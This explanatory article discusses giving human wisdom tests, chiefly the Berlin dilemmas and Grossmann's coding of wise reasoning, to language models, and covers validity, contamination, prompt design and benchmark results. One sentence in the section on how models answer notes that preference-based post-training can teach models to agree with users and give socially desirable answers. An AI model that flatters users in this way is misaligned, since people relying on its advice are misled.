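# Adapting psychological wisdom tests to language models

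## How psychologists test for wisdom, and what changes when a language model takes the test

A psychological test of wisdom scores how well someone understands or handles hard problems in life, such as a family conflict, a serious illness or a decision with no clearly right answer. Psychologists began to study wisdom seriously around 1980, and several research groups have since built tests, each based on its own definition of wisdom. Researchers now also give such tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Psychologists designed the tests for people, so what a model's score can mean depends on which of their assumptions about the test-taker still hold.

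### Four ways to test a person

In a performance measure, the researcher sets a task and scores the answer, regardless of how wise respondents think they are. The best-known example is the Berlin wisdom paradigm, which came out of the first large research programme on wisdom, led by Paul Baltes at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. A participant hears a stranger's problem described in a sentence or two and thinks aloud about what one could consider and do. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) gives this example: "A 15-year-old girl wants to move out of her family home immediately." Trained raters score the transcript on five published criteria. The Berlin group calls what it scores "wisdom-related knowledge", meaning expert knowledge about the conduct and meaning of life.

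Igor Grossmann and colleagues use a similar format to test for wise reasoning instead. Participants read about a personal or societal problem and explain how the situation might unfold and why. Coders then check each answer for intellectual humility, attention to other people's perspectives, recognition that things may change, and a search for compromise. A participant can do well without knowing much about the subject of the problem, such as teenagers.

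In interviews, psychologists ask people about their own problems instead of a stranger's. *How to measure wisdom* (2013), by Glück, König and colleagues, describes interviews with 170 Austrians about a very difficult experience and a serious past conflict. Interviewers asked how the person had felt at the time, how they had dealt with the event, how they saw it today and whether they had learned anything from it. Each participant came for two sessions of about an hour and a half, though some sessions ran to four hours.

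Self-report scales are a cheap way to test for wisdom. Respondents rate how well statements describe them, such as "I can chuckle at personal embarrassments" from the 40-item Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale. The Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale includes many reverse-keyed items, such as "Ignorance is bliss", where agreement lowers the score. The newer Situated Wise Reasoning Scale asks people to recall a recent conflict and rate how they reasoned during it, which ties their ratings to a specific event.

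The tests also differ in whether they measure general wisdom, which is insight into life as seen from outside, or personal wisdom, which is insight into one's own life. The stock example of the difference is an excellent psychotherapist whose private life is in disarray. The Berlin dilemmas measure general wisdom, while life interviews and most self-report items measure personal wisdom. Glück and Weststrate prefer a continuum of personal involvement, in which staying calm and open-minded is easy when the problem is a fictitious person's, harder when it is a client's, and hardest in a fight with one's own partner. A language model given a dilemma is always at the easy end of this continuum.

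### What the tests are supposed to measure

The methods vary because psychologists disagree about what wisdom is. The Berlin group defines it as expertise. Grossmann's group treats it as a way of reasoning that varies with the situation. Monika Ardelt, who wrote the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, defines it as a combination of personality traits: a desire to understand life deeply, a willingness to look at things from several sides, and compassion. Others see it as what some people gain from reflecting on their worst experiences.

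These definitions lead to different findings. Depending on the measure, wisdom has risen with age, fallen with age, peaked or dipped in midlife, or shown no relation to age. Correlations between wisdom measures seldom exceed .30, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the Austrian sample, the Berlin score and the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale correlated at .25, so a person could easily score high on one and only average on the other.

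Glück and Weststrate compare wisdom researchers to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and describe a different animal. Their best evidence comes from interviews in which people discussed their own hardships. When separate raters scored the same transcripts using criteria from four rival definitions of wisdom, the ratings correlated at .70 to .80. Ratings for the two definitions whose tests had correlated at only .25 correlated at .72. Glück and Weststrate conclude that the measures differ far more than the underlying ideas. That is encouraging, but part of the agreement can also be explained by raters' tendency to give a transcript that makes a good general impression high marks on any list of virtues.

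Researchers have proposed two consensus models to combine these parts. In Glück and Weststrate's "elephant model", a person needs openness, concern for others and control of emotion to use knowledge, self-reflection and awareness of their limits in difficult situations. Across ten published correlations between wisdom measures, pairs that shared more of the model's components tended to correlate more strongly (a rank correlation of .78). The Common Wisdom Model, which Grossmann and nine colleagues proposed in 2020, has a narrower core, which combines thinking that considers several perspectives and the limits of one's knowledge with a moral aim beyond oneself. These models have brought the field closer together more in theory than in practice. In the encyclopedia entry *Wisdom* (2024), Grossmann still describes the terminology as inconsistent, with no settled answer on whether empathy is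 part of wisdom or separate from it. The entry also lists the wisdom of artificial agents among the field's emerging topics.

In a 2026 symposium, Sternberg, Glück and Ferrari agree that wisdom aims at some greater good, requires humility about one's knowledge, depends on context and shows in how a person acts. They disagree about measurement. Glück favours it most, though she thinks an ideal test would observe behaviour in situations that call for wisdom, which no existing test does. Sternberg regards the whole search for a wisdom score as a red herring: "The measure of wisdom is in the action". He is especially critical of self-report, because people who rate themselves as very wise show a lack of humility, so one could equally read a low score as a sign of wisdom.

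Michel Ferrari doubts that instruments can measure wisdom at all. He once asked a 90-year-old man to describe a moment when he had been wise. The man said he had fallen while boarding a bus and broken his hip. His life had changed in that instant, and he thought the wisdom was in realising that every moment has the same potential. Ferrari still considers this the wisest remark in the study. He thinks it was wise because of how it changed the listener, which no rating scale would measure.

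This doesn't make the tests useless, but a model's high score on one of them is evidence of wisdom in only one sense of the word, and on Sternberg's view it is very weak evidence even of that kind of wisdom.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of scores across items, occasions or raters. Random error lowers reliability and weakens a test's correlations with other measures. The correlation between a test and any outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability, so a reliability of .40 caps it at about .63.

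The same arithmetic helps with the puzzle of the low correlations. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of what it would be without random error. Glück and colleagues report internal consistencies of .85 for the Berlin total and .86 for the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, which raises their correlation only from .25 to about .29. Noise in the scores, at least as these figures capture it, is not the main reason why the two tests disagree. (The Berlin figure covers ten ratings of a single answer, however. Participants discussed only one dilemma, and their scores might well have moved with another.)

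Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score in the intended way. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and two other bodies, rejects the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" because evidence supports a particular interpretation for a particular use. Earlier editions divided validity into separate types. Since 1999, the Standards have listed five sources of evidence that contribute to one argument (Sireci and Padilla, 2014, *Validating assessments*). Four of them matter most here.

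- **Content:** whether the tasks cover the thing to be measured. The Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale has eight items on humour, and the Berlin criteria have no place for it.
- **Response process:** whether respondents arrive at their answers in the way the interpretation assumes. Disagreeing with "Things often go wrong for me by no fault of my own" earns credit for taking responsibility, but someone may disagree because they believe that nothing ever goes wrong for them.
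- **Internal structure:** whether items that should go together do so. In the Austrian data the compassion items of the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale appeared to split into three clusters, two of them made up of reverse-keyed items.
- **Relations with other measures:** whether scores line up with what they should. Forty-seven of the Austrians had been nominated as wise by people who knew of them, and they outscored the rest on all four tests. On the Berlin measure the gap was 3.17 against 2.62 on a seven-point scale, and it became only marginally significant once the researchers controlled for education and vocabulary.

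The fifth source is the consequences of using the test. Very little of this evidence carries over when a program takes the test instead of a person.

### How a language model comes to answer

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The model learns these probabilities from a huge body of writing. In post-training, developers train the model further, which shapes how it answers users and describes itself. A common method rewards the responses that human judges prefer, which can teach a model to agree with users and give socially desirable answers.

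The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, including the question, any instructions and the conversation so far. Earlier replies therefore influence later ones, and a model that completes a questionnaire in a single conversation may be consistent partly because the prompt includes its previous answers.

A setting called temperature governs how the software picks tokens. At zero, it always takes the most probable token, and the same prompt gives nearly the same answer each time. At higher settings, it draws tokens at random in proportion to adjusted probabilities, so one model can give a thousand different answers to one dilemma. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, explains that researchers should not treat these answers as coming from a thousand participants, because they all come from one set of trained parameters.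 If a model's ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the mean for a thousand answers is about 0.016. That standard error applies only to this model's average under this exact wording, and a small change of wording might move the average by far more.

### What the tests take for granted

The evidence in Lin's review comes mostly from personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas and similar instruments, and hardly any of it from wisdom tests. Much of it was collected from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old by late 2026, so the sizes of the effects may have changed. The same assumptions are in question when a language model takes a wisdom test.

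Scoring a person's answers assumes that they come from one fairly stable respondent. Ardelt found a correlation of .85 between people's scores on the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale ten months apart. Language models can be less consistent. Oh and Demberg reversed many of the models' apparent moral preferences just by relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", and Sühr and colleagues found that models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. GPT-3.5 Turbo did give stable personality scores over about four months and two versions, but a prompt that assigned it a character could shift those scores, which makes it hard to say whose personality the questionnaire had measured.

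Many items also assume that the test-taker has life experience. Any adult can answer "I have overcome many painful events in my life" truthfully, but a model can only give a plausible answer. How much this matters depends on where wisdom comes from, which researchers have long disputed. Glück and Weststrate note that the Berlin model does not require life knowledge to come from personal experience, whereas some researchers hold that only personal experience can produce wisdom. Developmental theories fall in between and allow that people can learn from what happened to others. If the Berlin model is right, a system that has learned only from text could have wisdom-related knowledge, but the stricter view rules this out regardless of how the system scores.

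Another difference is that participants in Berlin studies do not know the scoring criteria, or even that the test is about wisdom. The criteria and idealised sample answers have been in print for decades and may well be in a model's training data, which is known as contamination. Its effect on scores is hard to determine, and knowing more about the aim does not always help people. In one experiment by Glück and Baltes, some participants performed worse when told to answer wisely.

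Finally, the meaning of a score depends on the human samples that researchers used to establish which items belong together and what counts as high. Comparing a model with those people requires measurement invariance, which means that the items relate to the trait in the same way in both groups. In personality research, the pattern found in people's answers has fitted models' answers poorly.

### The dual-validity framework

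Lin proposes that studies of language models meet the standards of both psychometrics, which concern what a score means, and experimental design, which concern whether a change in the score has the cause the researcher thinks it has. For example, people reason more wisely about a friend's problem than about their own, and a researcher might give a model both versions and find the same gap. But if the two prompts also differ in length, or the developer updated the model between runs, that difference may have caused the gap instead. Lin suggests systematically varying the irrelevant features alongside the one of interest.

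Stronger claims require more evidence. A researcher who uses a model to code human transcripts needs to show that its codes are accurate and robust to rewording of the prompt. Claiming that the model itself reasons wisely requires evidence of reliability and validity gathered on models. Using the model as a stand-in for human participants also requires that its answers match both the average and the spread of human answers. The most demanding claim is that the model sheds light on how people think, which requires its internal workings to resemble human cognition in some informative way.

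Lin emphasizes response processes, arguing that if a model endorses an item about worry because of patterns in text, the score does not measure anxiety. This seems right for self-report but is less decisive for the Berlin dilemmas, because their designers claim to measure knowledge, and an answer can show knowledge however it was produced. AERA's guidance is compatible with this exception, since evidence about process matters most when the interpretation of a score includes a claim about process. Contamination raises a related problem, though, because a model that mentions uncertainty only because published sample answers do can earn the same rating as one that mentions it because the dilemma calls for it.

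## Life dilemmas scored on the five Berlin criteria

The Berlin wisdom paradigm is the easiest wisdom test to justify giving to a language model, because its designers claim to measure only knowledge. But the scores get their meaning from a long procedure. *Manual for the Assessment of Wisdom-Related Knowledge* (Staudinger, Smith and Baltes, 1994) sets out the steps, some of which make sense only for a person who is talking.

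### From a spoken answer to five scores

Participants first practise thinking aloud, which means saying whatever comes to mind while working on a problem, without planning or explaining what they say. They multiply 24 by 36, name 20 animals and recall every turn they took on the way to the laboratory. After each exercise they recount the steps in their thinking, so the interviewer can catch thoughts they left unspoken. Then they plan a special dinner for eight and a move to another city. The interviewer's feedback on these two plans gives them some coaching before the real task, by encouraging them to consider several possibilities, go into detail and criticise their own suggestions.

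For that task, participants read a dilemma aloud from a card and talk until they have nothing to add. One dilemma in the manual concerns Joyce, a 60-year-old widow who has just opened her own business when she learns that her son now has two small children to care for. She could give up the business and live with him, or help pay for childcare. Participants may ask for more information, but the interviewer never supplies it because the researchers only want to know what people would ask. After ten seconds of silence the interviewer says "please continue speaking" and otherwise keeps quiet. A typist transcribes the recording word for word and marks any pause longer than two seconds.

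The Berlin group found its raters mostly through newspaper advertisements, looking for people who often give advice and have experience judging texts. Raters first attend a general session of about five hours on common errors, such as leniency, avoiding the ends of the scale and favouring speakers who resemble themselves. They practise on fairy tales of different lengths to learn that a longer text isn't necessarily a better one. Each rater then learns a single criterion and hears nothing about the other four until the rating is over. Training for all the criteria takes six or seven days and ends when the raters can match and explain the project's scores for three sample answers about Joyce, which the researchers wrote to deserve low, middling and high scores.

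Raters score each transcript from 1 to 7 by how closely it resembles an ideal answer, which they and their trainer have worked out in discussion. They judge the considerations and reasons and ignore the decision, so an answer in which Joyce goes to live with her son can score as high as one in which she stays in business.

### The five criteria

The manual defines each criterion at length and describes what earns a 1, a 4 and a 7.

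- **Factual knowledge** covers human nature, the usual course of a life, particular events and the workings of institutions. An answer that raises more themes than the dilemma mentions, but treats them superficially, earns a 4. A 7 requires breadth and at least two themes explored in depth.
- **Procedural knowledge** is know-how, such as weighing costs and benefits, choosing goals before means, and judging whom to involve and when to offer advice. Mentioning two scenarios, some of the people involved and a few strategies earns a 4. For a 7, the speaker works through the scenarios in detail and points out important gaps in the information.
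- **Lifespan contextualism** means relating the problem to the person's age, culture, historical period and biography, and seeing how these affect one another. A husband's death, for example, has different consequences depending on the widow's age, whether she has children and whether the economy is in crisis. Merely remarking that someone is still young earns a 1.
- **Value relativism** means considering the problem in light of the values of the people involved, which may differ from one's own. The manual adds that total relativism is unacceptable, because there may be a few universal values. Dogmatic statements ("Wives should...") earn a 1.
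- **Recognition and management of uncertainty** means knowing that nobody can have all the information or predict the future, and making good decisions anyway. Recognising uncertainty and making very good assumptions about what is likely earns a 4. A 7 also requires ways of dealing with the unexpected, such as alternative plans and later checks on whether a decision still fits.

The researchers treat the two knowledge criteria as basic to any expertise and the other three as specific to wisdom. The review *Wisdom* (Baltes and Staudinger, 2000) counts an answer as wise only if it scores high on all five criteria, for example above 5 on each. An excellent plan that takes one set of values for granted would therefore not count as wise.

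### How people score

In *Wisdom-Related Knowledge*, Smith and Baltes (1990) collected answers from 60 people aged 25 to 81 and considered only 5% of the answers wise. The wise answers came equally from the young, middle-aged and older groups.

Later work also found little effect of age. Across four studies with 533 adults, average scores were flat from about 25 to 75, with signs of a decline after that. Most of the growth seems to happen between 15 and 25. These studies compared different people at different ages, so differences between generations could hide some changes with age.

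Profession matters more. Clinical psychologists scored higher than other graduates in two studies, though they averaged only 3.8. They may have done better because psychologists wrote the test. To check this, the Berlin group tested 21 public figures whom a panel of non-psychologists had picked as wise from 156 candidates. None was a psychologist, yet they did at least as well as the clinicians and scored highest of any group on a dilemma about a friend who threatens suicide.

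Staudinger, Lopez and Baltes (1997, *The Psychometric Location of Wisdom-Related Performance*) gave 125 people in the Berlin area three dilemmas and 33 other measures to find out how much the test overlaps with existing ones. Openness to experience had the strongest correlation with the Berlin score, at .42, followed by a few measures of thinking style and creativity. Vocabulary correlated at .34 and abstract reasoning at .29. Ten of the measures together explained 40% of the variance in scores, but only 2% was unique to intelligence. The 40% is probably too high, because the researchers chose these ten from the 33 for how well they predicted scores in the same data, and even ten measures of pure noise would explain about 8% on average in a sample of this size. Reasoning ability is therefore a weak guide to a person's Berlin score, and there is no reason to expect a model's exam results to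 predict its Berlin score any better.

Staudinger and colleagues assigned two raters to each criterion, and the raters agreed moderately well. The consistency of their ratings (Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect) averaged .71 and ranged from .57 to .89. For two raters, alpha equals 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the correlation between them, so an alpha of .71 implies a correlation of about .55. With this much noise, an answer near the threshold for "wise" passes or fails partly by luck. Combining all the ratings gave much higher consistency, with an alpha of .93 for the five scales across the three dilemmas.

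In earlier studies, lay readers' ratings of the transcripts' wisdom correlated at .79 with the Berlin scores. That's good evidence that the criteria capture something people recognise as wisdom, although the lay readers and the Berlin raters may also have given higher scores to long answers that sounded thoughtful. The manual's instructions are to disregard length, but its high-scoring sample answer is about twice as long as its low-scoring one.

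### The girl who wants to marry

One of the best-known Berlin dilemmas reads: "A 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away." The participant says what the girl, or anyone advising her, should consider and do. Both answers below are invented.

Weak answer (invented):

> Fifteen is far too young. She should finish school and forget about it, and her parents should keep her away from the boy until she comes to her senses. A year from now she won't remember his name.

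Strong answer (invented):

> I'd want to know why it has to be now. She might be in love, or pregnant, or trying to get out of a house where someone hits her, and each of those needs something different. At fifteen a few months can feel like forever, and a flat no may only push her closer to him. Her grandmother may have married at that age and been happy, but she probably wasn't giving up school to do it, and the law may not allow it now. If her family sees early marriage as honourable, I wouldn't start by telling them they're wrong. But it has to be her own wish, so I'd talk to her alone before I talked to her parents. If she's in danger at home, she needs somewhere safe to stay this week, and a wedding isn't the only way to get it. If she isn't, I'd suggest an engagement while she stays at school, and we'd all talk again in six months. I may be misjudging the boy, but if he starts keeping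 her from her friends, we'd talk sooner.

These scores apply the manual's general descriptions. A trained panel could easily differ by a point.

| Criterion | Weak | Strong | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 2 | 6 | The weak answer mentions school and parents in passing. The strong one covers several motives and follows up on danger at home and on how teenagers react to a refusal. |
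| Procedural knowledge | 1 | 6 | The weak answer has one plan and no alternatives. The strong one has two scenarios and a reason for speaking to the girl first. |
| Lifespan contextualism | 1 | 5 | "Far too young" is the whole of the weak answer's context. The strong one compares two generations but hardly mentions the girl's later life. |
| Value relativism | 1 | 6 | The weak answer lays down the law. The strong one respects the family's values and insists on the girl's free consent. |
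| Uncertainty | 1 | 6 | The weak answer predicts the future and asks nothing. The strong one sets a date for a review and names a reason to bring it forward. |

The strong answer averages 5.8 and still isn't wise by Baltes and Staudinger's example threshold, because its 5 for contextualism is not above 5.

Another invented reply, in a style familiar from chatbots, reads: "Every situation is different, and it's hard to know what is best without more information. She may want to speak to a trusted adult or a counsellor." This recognises uncertainty, but it would fit equally well in an answer about a girl who wants to leave school. It deserves less than a 4, because a 4 also requires very good assumptions about what is likely to happen. Managing uncertainty means choosing something to do now and saying what would change the plan. In the manual's high-scoring sample, for example, the speaker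 suggests that Joyce try living with her son for a week or two before she decides.

Fluent text can more easily score well on the two knowledge criteria. For factual knowledge, the manual states that it has few concrete examples and tells raters to rely mainly on "the impression that the author has thoroughly pondered over life problems". A language model can mention pregnancy, family pressure, the law and schooling in one paragraph because they often appear together in its training text. It can also list three options with the advantages and drawbacks of each, which helps with procedural knowledge. The manual says that a mere list of themes is not enough, but raters still have to decide whether a well-written paragraph shows depth. A person usually needs experience or hard thought to cover that many considerations, so breadth is better evidence of pondering in a person than in a model.

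The criteria also do little to penalise bad guesses. In the high-scoring sample, the speaker wonders whether Joyce caused her son's separation, though the dilemma contains no evidence that she did.

If this is right, models should do better on the knowledge criteria than on the other three. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) give another reason to expect this pattern in *Imagining and building wise machines*, an opinion article which argues that AI systems particularly struggle to choose between strategies and adjust them, which takes intellectual humility and sensitivity to context. Berlin scores would be one way to test the prediction. In people, the five criteria correlate at roughly .50 to .77, so averaging them loses little information. That may not hold for models, so researchers should report the five scores separately.

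### Giving the dilemma to a model

A Berlin score gets its meaning from trained raters and a comparison with humans. An informal trial, such as pasting the marriage dilemma into a chatbot and reading the reply, lacks both. The design below is a proposal for a fuller test, without results.

**Prompt wording.** The model should get the same task as a human participant, including the invitation to say what further information it would need. Since participants get some coaching, the prompt should also ask for detail, several possibilities and criticism of the model's own suggestions. It should not mention wisdom or the criteria, or tell the model to play a wise adviser. It should also avoid the phrase "could you be wrong?". Johnson and colleagues report that this leads models to bring up possible errors and biases, which would raise the uncertainty score only because the prompt asked for them.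 Testing three differently worded versions of the prompt would show how much the wording affects the scores.

A test could use three dilemmas in three wordings and run each combination in 20 fresh conversations, which would produce 180 answers. At least one dilemma should be new, because the published ones may be in the training data. Researchers should run the model at its usual temperature and report the share of answers that reach the threshold for "wise", rather than the best answer, which would mostly reflect luck.

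A model can write two thousand words as easily as two hundred, and each extra paragraph gives it another chance to meet a criterion. Limiting both people and models to 400 words would remove most of this advantage. Comparing the limited model answers with a second batch written without the limit would show how much length alone raises the scores.

**Human answers.** Spoken transcripts are full of pauses and false starts, so raters would spot the human ones at once. It would be better to ask 60 people to type answers to the same three dilemmas, adding 180 texts. The models' scores would then be compared with these people's scores rather than with published averages, which come from spoken answers and different raters.

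**Blind raters.** Before rating, an assistant should strip headings, bullet points and phrases such as "as an AI" from the model's answers and shuffle those answers with the human ones. If single raters correlate at .55, averaging four of them gives a reliability of about .83, against .71 for two. Four raters for each of the five criteria makes 20 raters, each reading 360 texts, close to the 375 that each rater read for Staudinger and colleagues. At the end, the raters should guess which texts came from a model. If they guess well, their opinions of chatbots may have influenced the scores. A model coder would be much cheaper, but researchers would first have to show that it agrees with trained people.

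### Thinking aloud and written reasoning

A person who thinks aloud produces one transcript, which is scored as the answer. Many models now produce two texts, written reasoning followed by an answer. The reasoning resembles a think-aloud transcript in that it often wanders and backtracks as speech does. It also affects the answer, because each written step becomes part of the input for the next. But a researcher who scored both texts together would give the model a second chance to mention points that earn credit.

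A bigger problem is that the written reasoning may be incomplete, because a model does a great deal of computation for every token and nothing guarantees that the text reflects all of it. People leave thoughts unspoken too, which is why Berlin interviewers ask them to recount their steps. Asking a model to do the same would produce a plausible account based largely on the text already in the conversation, so it would be a poor check on what that text left out. Telling the model to write without planning wouldn't help much either, because it might just imitate someone thinking aloud.

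Gaps in the written reasoning matter less for a test of knowledge than for a test of how a model thinks. A model that suggests the girl may be trying to escape violence at home evidently has that knowledge available, but one that doesn't mention violence may or may not have it. Written reasoning can therefore add to the evidence of what a model knows, but it can't replace thinking aloud as a record of how the answer was reached.

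The reasoning, whether hidden or visible, also gives a model time to think that Berlin participants don't usually get. In one experiment, some people first discussed a dilemma with someone close to them, or imagined discussing it with a person of their choice. When they also had time to reflect before answering, their scores rose by nearly one standard deviation. The 60 people in the proposed comparison should therefore have time to think before they type.

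The main score should be based on the final answer, because users would act on it. Where the developer makes the written reasoning available, separate raters can score that too. If the reasoning weighs several ways the engagement could go wrong and the final answer only recommends a counsellor, the model identified uncertainties it could have helped the user manage but left them out of its advice.

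## Advice-column letters and the coding of wise reasoning

The Berlin dilemmas are only a sentence or two long, so participants have to imagine who the people are and what has already happened between them. In *Getting Wisdom*, Grossmann (2012) objected that such short descriptions leave out the social context, which may be critical for judging wisdom. His participants read longer accounts of conflicts and mostly had to predict what would happen next.

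### From a letter to a score

In Grossmann's first study, people read three made-up newspaper reports about countries they knew little about. One described a dispute in Tajikistan over whether immigrants from Kyrgyzstan should give up their customs. In the second study, they read three real letters to the American advice column "Dear Abby", each about 150 to 180 words long, on conflicts between siblings, friends and spouses.

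One letter that Grossmann's group has used comes from a woman whose husband, Ralph, has a brother, Curt, and a sister, Dawn. The siblings' parents died six years ago and still have no headstone. Dawn has now chosen and ordered an expensive one by herself and expects her brothers to pay their share.

After each letter, an interviewer asked how the story developed, why it went that way, what the final outcome was and what should be done. Nobody could know the answers to the first three questions, so the responses showed how people dealt with missing information. Two coders read the transcripts without knowing the speaker's age, sex or social class, or what the study was meant to find. They rated each transcript from 1 ("not at all") to 3 ("a great deal") on six dimensions.

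The answers in this table are invented. Grossmann's own examples are of low and high answers, so the middle column is the least certain.

| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' perspectives | Dawn just wants her own way. | Dawn feels guilty, but she should have asked. | Dawn has felt guilty for six years. To her brothers it's a bill for something they had no say in. |
| Change | They'll be fighting about this forever. | Dawn may calm down. | She's angry now, but once the stone is up and they've all visited it, the money may matter less to her. |
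| Several outcomes | The brothers will pay. | They'll pay, or maybe they won't. | One might pay and the other refuse, or both might pay and resent it, or Dawn might let it go. |
| Limits of knowledge | The brothers don't care about their parents. | I'm not sure why they waited so long. | I don't know what it cost or whether they can afford it, and my answer depends on both. |
| Compromise | Dawn ordered it, so Dawn pays. | They should meet in the middle. | Each brother could pay a third of the price of a plain stone, and Dawn could cover the rest. |
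| Resolution | They'll stop speaking, and that's that. | They'll get over it. | They need to settle this in one conversation, and agree to decide together next time. |

*Wisdom in Context* (Grossmann, 2017) uses only four dimensions. It counts predicting several outcomes as part of change and does not score resolution separately.

A high score on perspectives requires more than naming the two sides of a conflict. In Grossmann's example of a low-scoring answer, a participant predicted that economic interests would want immigration to continue and that traditionalists would try to stop it. The high-scoring answer describes immigrants who are upset because their children are not growing up as they would have in their homeland.

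The coders agreed fairly well. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, ranged from .61 to .75 for the newspaper stories and from .52 to .98 for the letters. People's scores were much less consistent from one letter to the next. For any one dimension, the average correlation (*r*) between scores on different letters was only .10 to .29. The average of three letters therefore has a reliability of 3*r*/(1 + 2*r*), or about .25 to .55. Combining all the dimensions and both studies raised the reliability to .80, so the overall score is usable, but a person's humility score on one letter only weakly predicts their humility score on the next.

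Grossmann now sees this inconsistency as a finding about wisdom itself. In a diary study he reviews, adults reported for nine days how they had thought about each day's biggest challenge. Their scores on different days correlated at about .20, and people varied at least as much from day to day as they differed from one another. These scores were self-reported, but they fit the interview results.

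Grossmann also checked whether the coding matched other people's idea of wisdom. He showed 141 wisdom researchers and professionals four answers to the same story, two that had scored well above average and two well below, and asked which were the wisest and the least wise. *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age* (2010), the journal article on this research, presents the result as support for the coding. But the experts had probably read much of the same literature as Grossmann, so their agreement is better evidence that they share his definition of wisdom than that the definition is correct.

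### Age and well-being

Grossmann recruited 247 adults by choosing households at random from a Michigan phone book, and about 200 of them returned within a year for the letters. Older people scored higher on all six dimensions for the newspaper stories and on all but resolution and the limits of knowledge for the letters. Age correlated with the overall score at .51 in the first study and .21 in the second. Across both studies, the top fifth of scorers were 65 years old on average, and everyone else was 45. The older participants were slower on tests of processing speed, and in the first study they wandered off topic more often. Longer answers scored higher, but the effect of age was the same after controlling for length.

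This differs from the flat age trend in the Berlin studies. Grossmann attributes the difference partly to those studies' short dilemmas and well-educated volunteers. But the advantage he found for older people has limits. According to *Aging and wisdom*, a review of research on ageing and decision-making, a later study found no age difference when Americans reasoned about their own conflicts. In Japan, young adults reasoned more wisely than young Americans, and age mattered less. As with the Berlin results, differences between generations could explain some of the age effect.

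*A route to well-being* (2013) used the same approach with a random sample of Americans. People who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with their lives, had better relationships, and reported less negative emotion and less depressive brooding. Grossmann's later review finds the link with less negative emotion fairly consistent, while the link with life satisfaction varies between samples and methods. The direction of causation is uncertain, since people in happy families may find it easier to be generous about a stranger's quarrel.

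These correlations are one reason to take people's scores seriously, but a model has no marriage or friendships for its score to predict. The nearest substitute might be to follow users who act on a model's advice and see whether their conflicts go better, though validating a test this way would be slow and expensive.

### The 2024 trial

In 2024, Grossmann's team tried the coding for the BBC on two leading models of the time, GPT-4 and Claude Opus, using a story about a bedtime quarrel. The models scored two out of three for recognising change, for seeking compromise and for looking for a resolution, but zero for intellectual humility and for considering other perspectives. Grossmann warned that this was a quick exercise, not a rigorous study.

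The Michigan studies used a 1-to-3 scale with no zero, so we can't tell from these figures whether the models did better or worse than those participants. One story is also a very small sample. If models vary between stories as much as people do, another quarrel could have produced a different profile. The models could have mentioned everyone in the quarrel and still scored zero for perspectives, because merely naming both sides earns little credit.

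The wording of the questions also matters. The Michigan interviewers asked for predictions and reasons before they asked what should be done, and a chatbot that goes straight to advice has fewer chances to admit what it doesn't know. Even in people, a small change in instructions can change scores. *The Factors That Foster Wise Reasoning*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which graduating students thought about their job prospects during a recession. Students who imagined their careers from a distant observer's perspective showed more humility and more awareness of change than those who imagined events before their own eyes.

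Both models are now several generations old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. A proper repeat would need many stories, along with the human comparison group and blind raters proposed for the Berlin dilemmas.

### Judging a dilemma from someone else's position

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test of a related skill, run on models from 2024 and 2025. The researchers collected 345 long, human-written dilemmas with serious consequences, such as which patient should receive a kidney. For each dilemma they wrote 11 descriptions of a "Character A" with particular values, which makes 3,795 perspectives. The model reads the dilemma and one description, then answers "Yes", "No" or "Ambiguous" to whether Character A would find a certain action acceptable. The task requires a model to set aside its own view and to recognise when someone is torn, though it is not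 a wisdom test.

Some characters see both sides but give one priority, so the right answer is yes or no. GPT-5 was correct on 95% of these cases. Other characters hold the two competing values equally, so the right answer is "Ambiguous". GPT-5 was correct on 24% of these, below the 33% expected from random guessing. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 51%, and the best of the 14 models, the older Mistral-123B, reached 63%. Two people who knew nothing about the research answered questions on 50 of the dilemmas and got 93% right overall, which suggests that the descriptions were clear enough.

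GPT-5 understood most of the characters' values, so its main weakness seems to have been a strong tendency to pick a side. The same tendency may explain Lee and colleagues' finding that models struggle when a character's values change. When a character had once favoured one side and was now torn, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% for the earlier view to 60% for the current one, where the correct answer was always "Ambiguous". When a character's values had been challenged but stayed the same, GPT-5's accuracy fell by only 4 points between the two questions, and the other three reasoning models' fell by between 4 and 14. For these models, at least, change itself seems to have been a smaller problem than the tendency to pick a side.

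Handling a balanced conflict wisely takes more than recognising it. Someone who is torn about a transplant still has to decide, and CLASH does not allow an answer such as "find out how long each patient can wait". A model could score well by learning to say "Ambiguous" more often, without getting better at helping people decide.

Lee and colleagues also compared some models' written reasoning with their answers. In one case, Qwen3-32B considered whether Character A would take money from a customer's account without consent to save a colleague's job. It reasoned that the answer was maybe no, but that the character might see the act as a necessary evil. Its final answer was "No". A coder would find some recognition of uncertainty in the reasoning but none in the answer.

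### The 2026 proposal

Johnson and colleagues, including Grossmann, propose a more thorough way to evaluate wisdom in machines, based on a distinction between two kinds of strategy. Object-level strategies produce possible solutions and include rules of thumb such as "prioritise family relationships", stories about how events might unfold, and formal calculations. Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones by seeking missing information, choosing between conflicting strategies and checking whether the result makes sense.

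Their term "perspectival metacognition" refers to the metacognitive skills that coordinate different viewpoints on a problem with no single correct answer. They list six:

- knowing the limits of one's knowledge
- deferring to people who know more
- considering several ways events could unfold
- noticing how this situation differs from others
- seeking other perspectives
- balancing competing interests

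In one of their examples, a world-class cardiologist asks a junior colleague for advice because he knows the patient's history better. The list overlaps heavily with Grossmann's coding, though Grossmann's has no separate dimension for deference to expertise.

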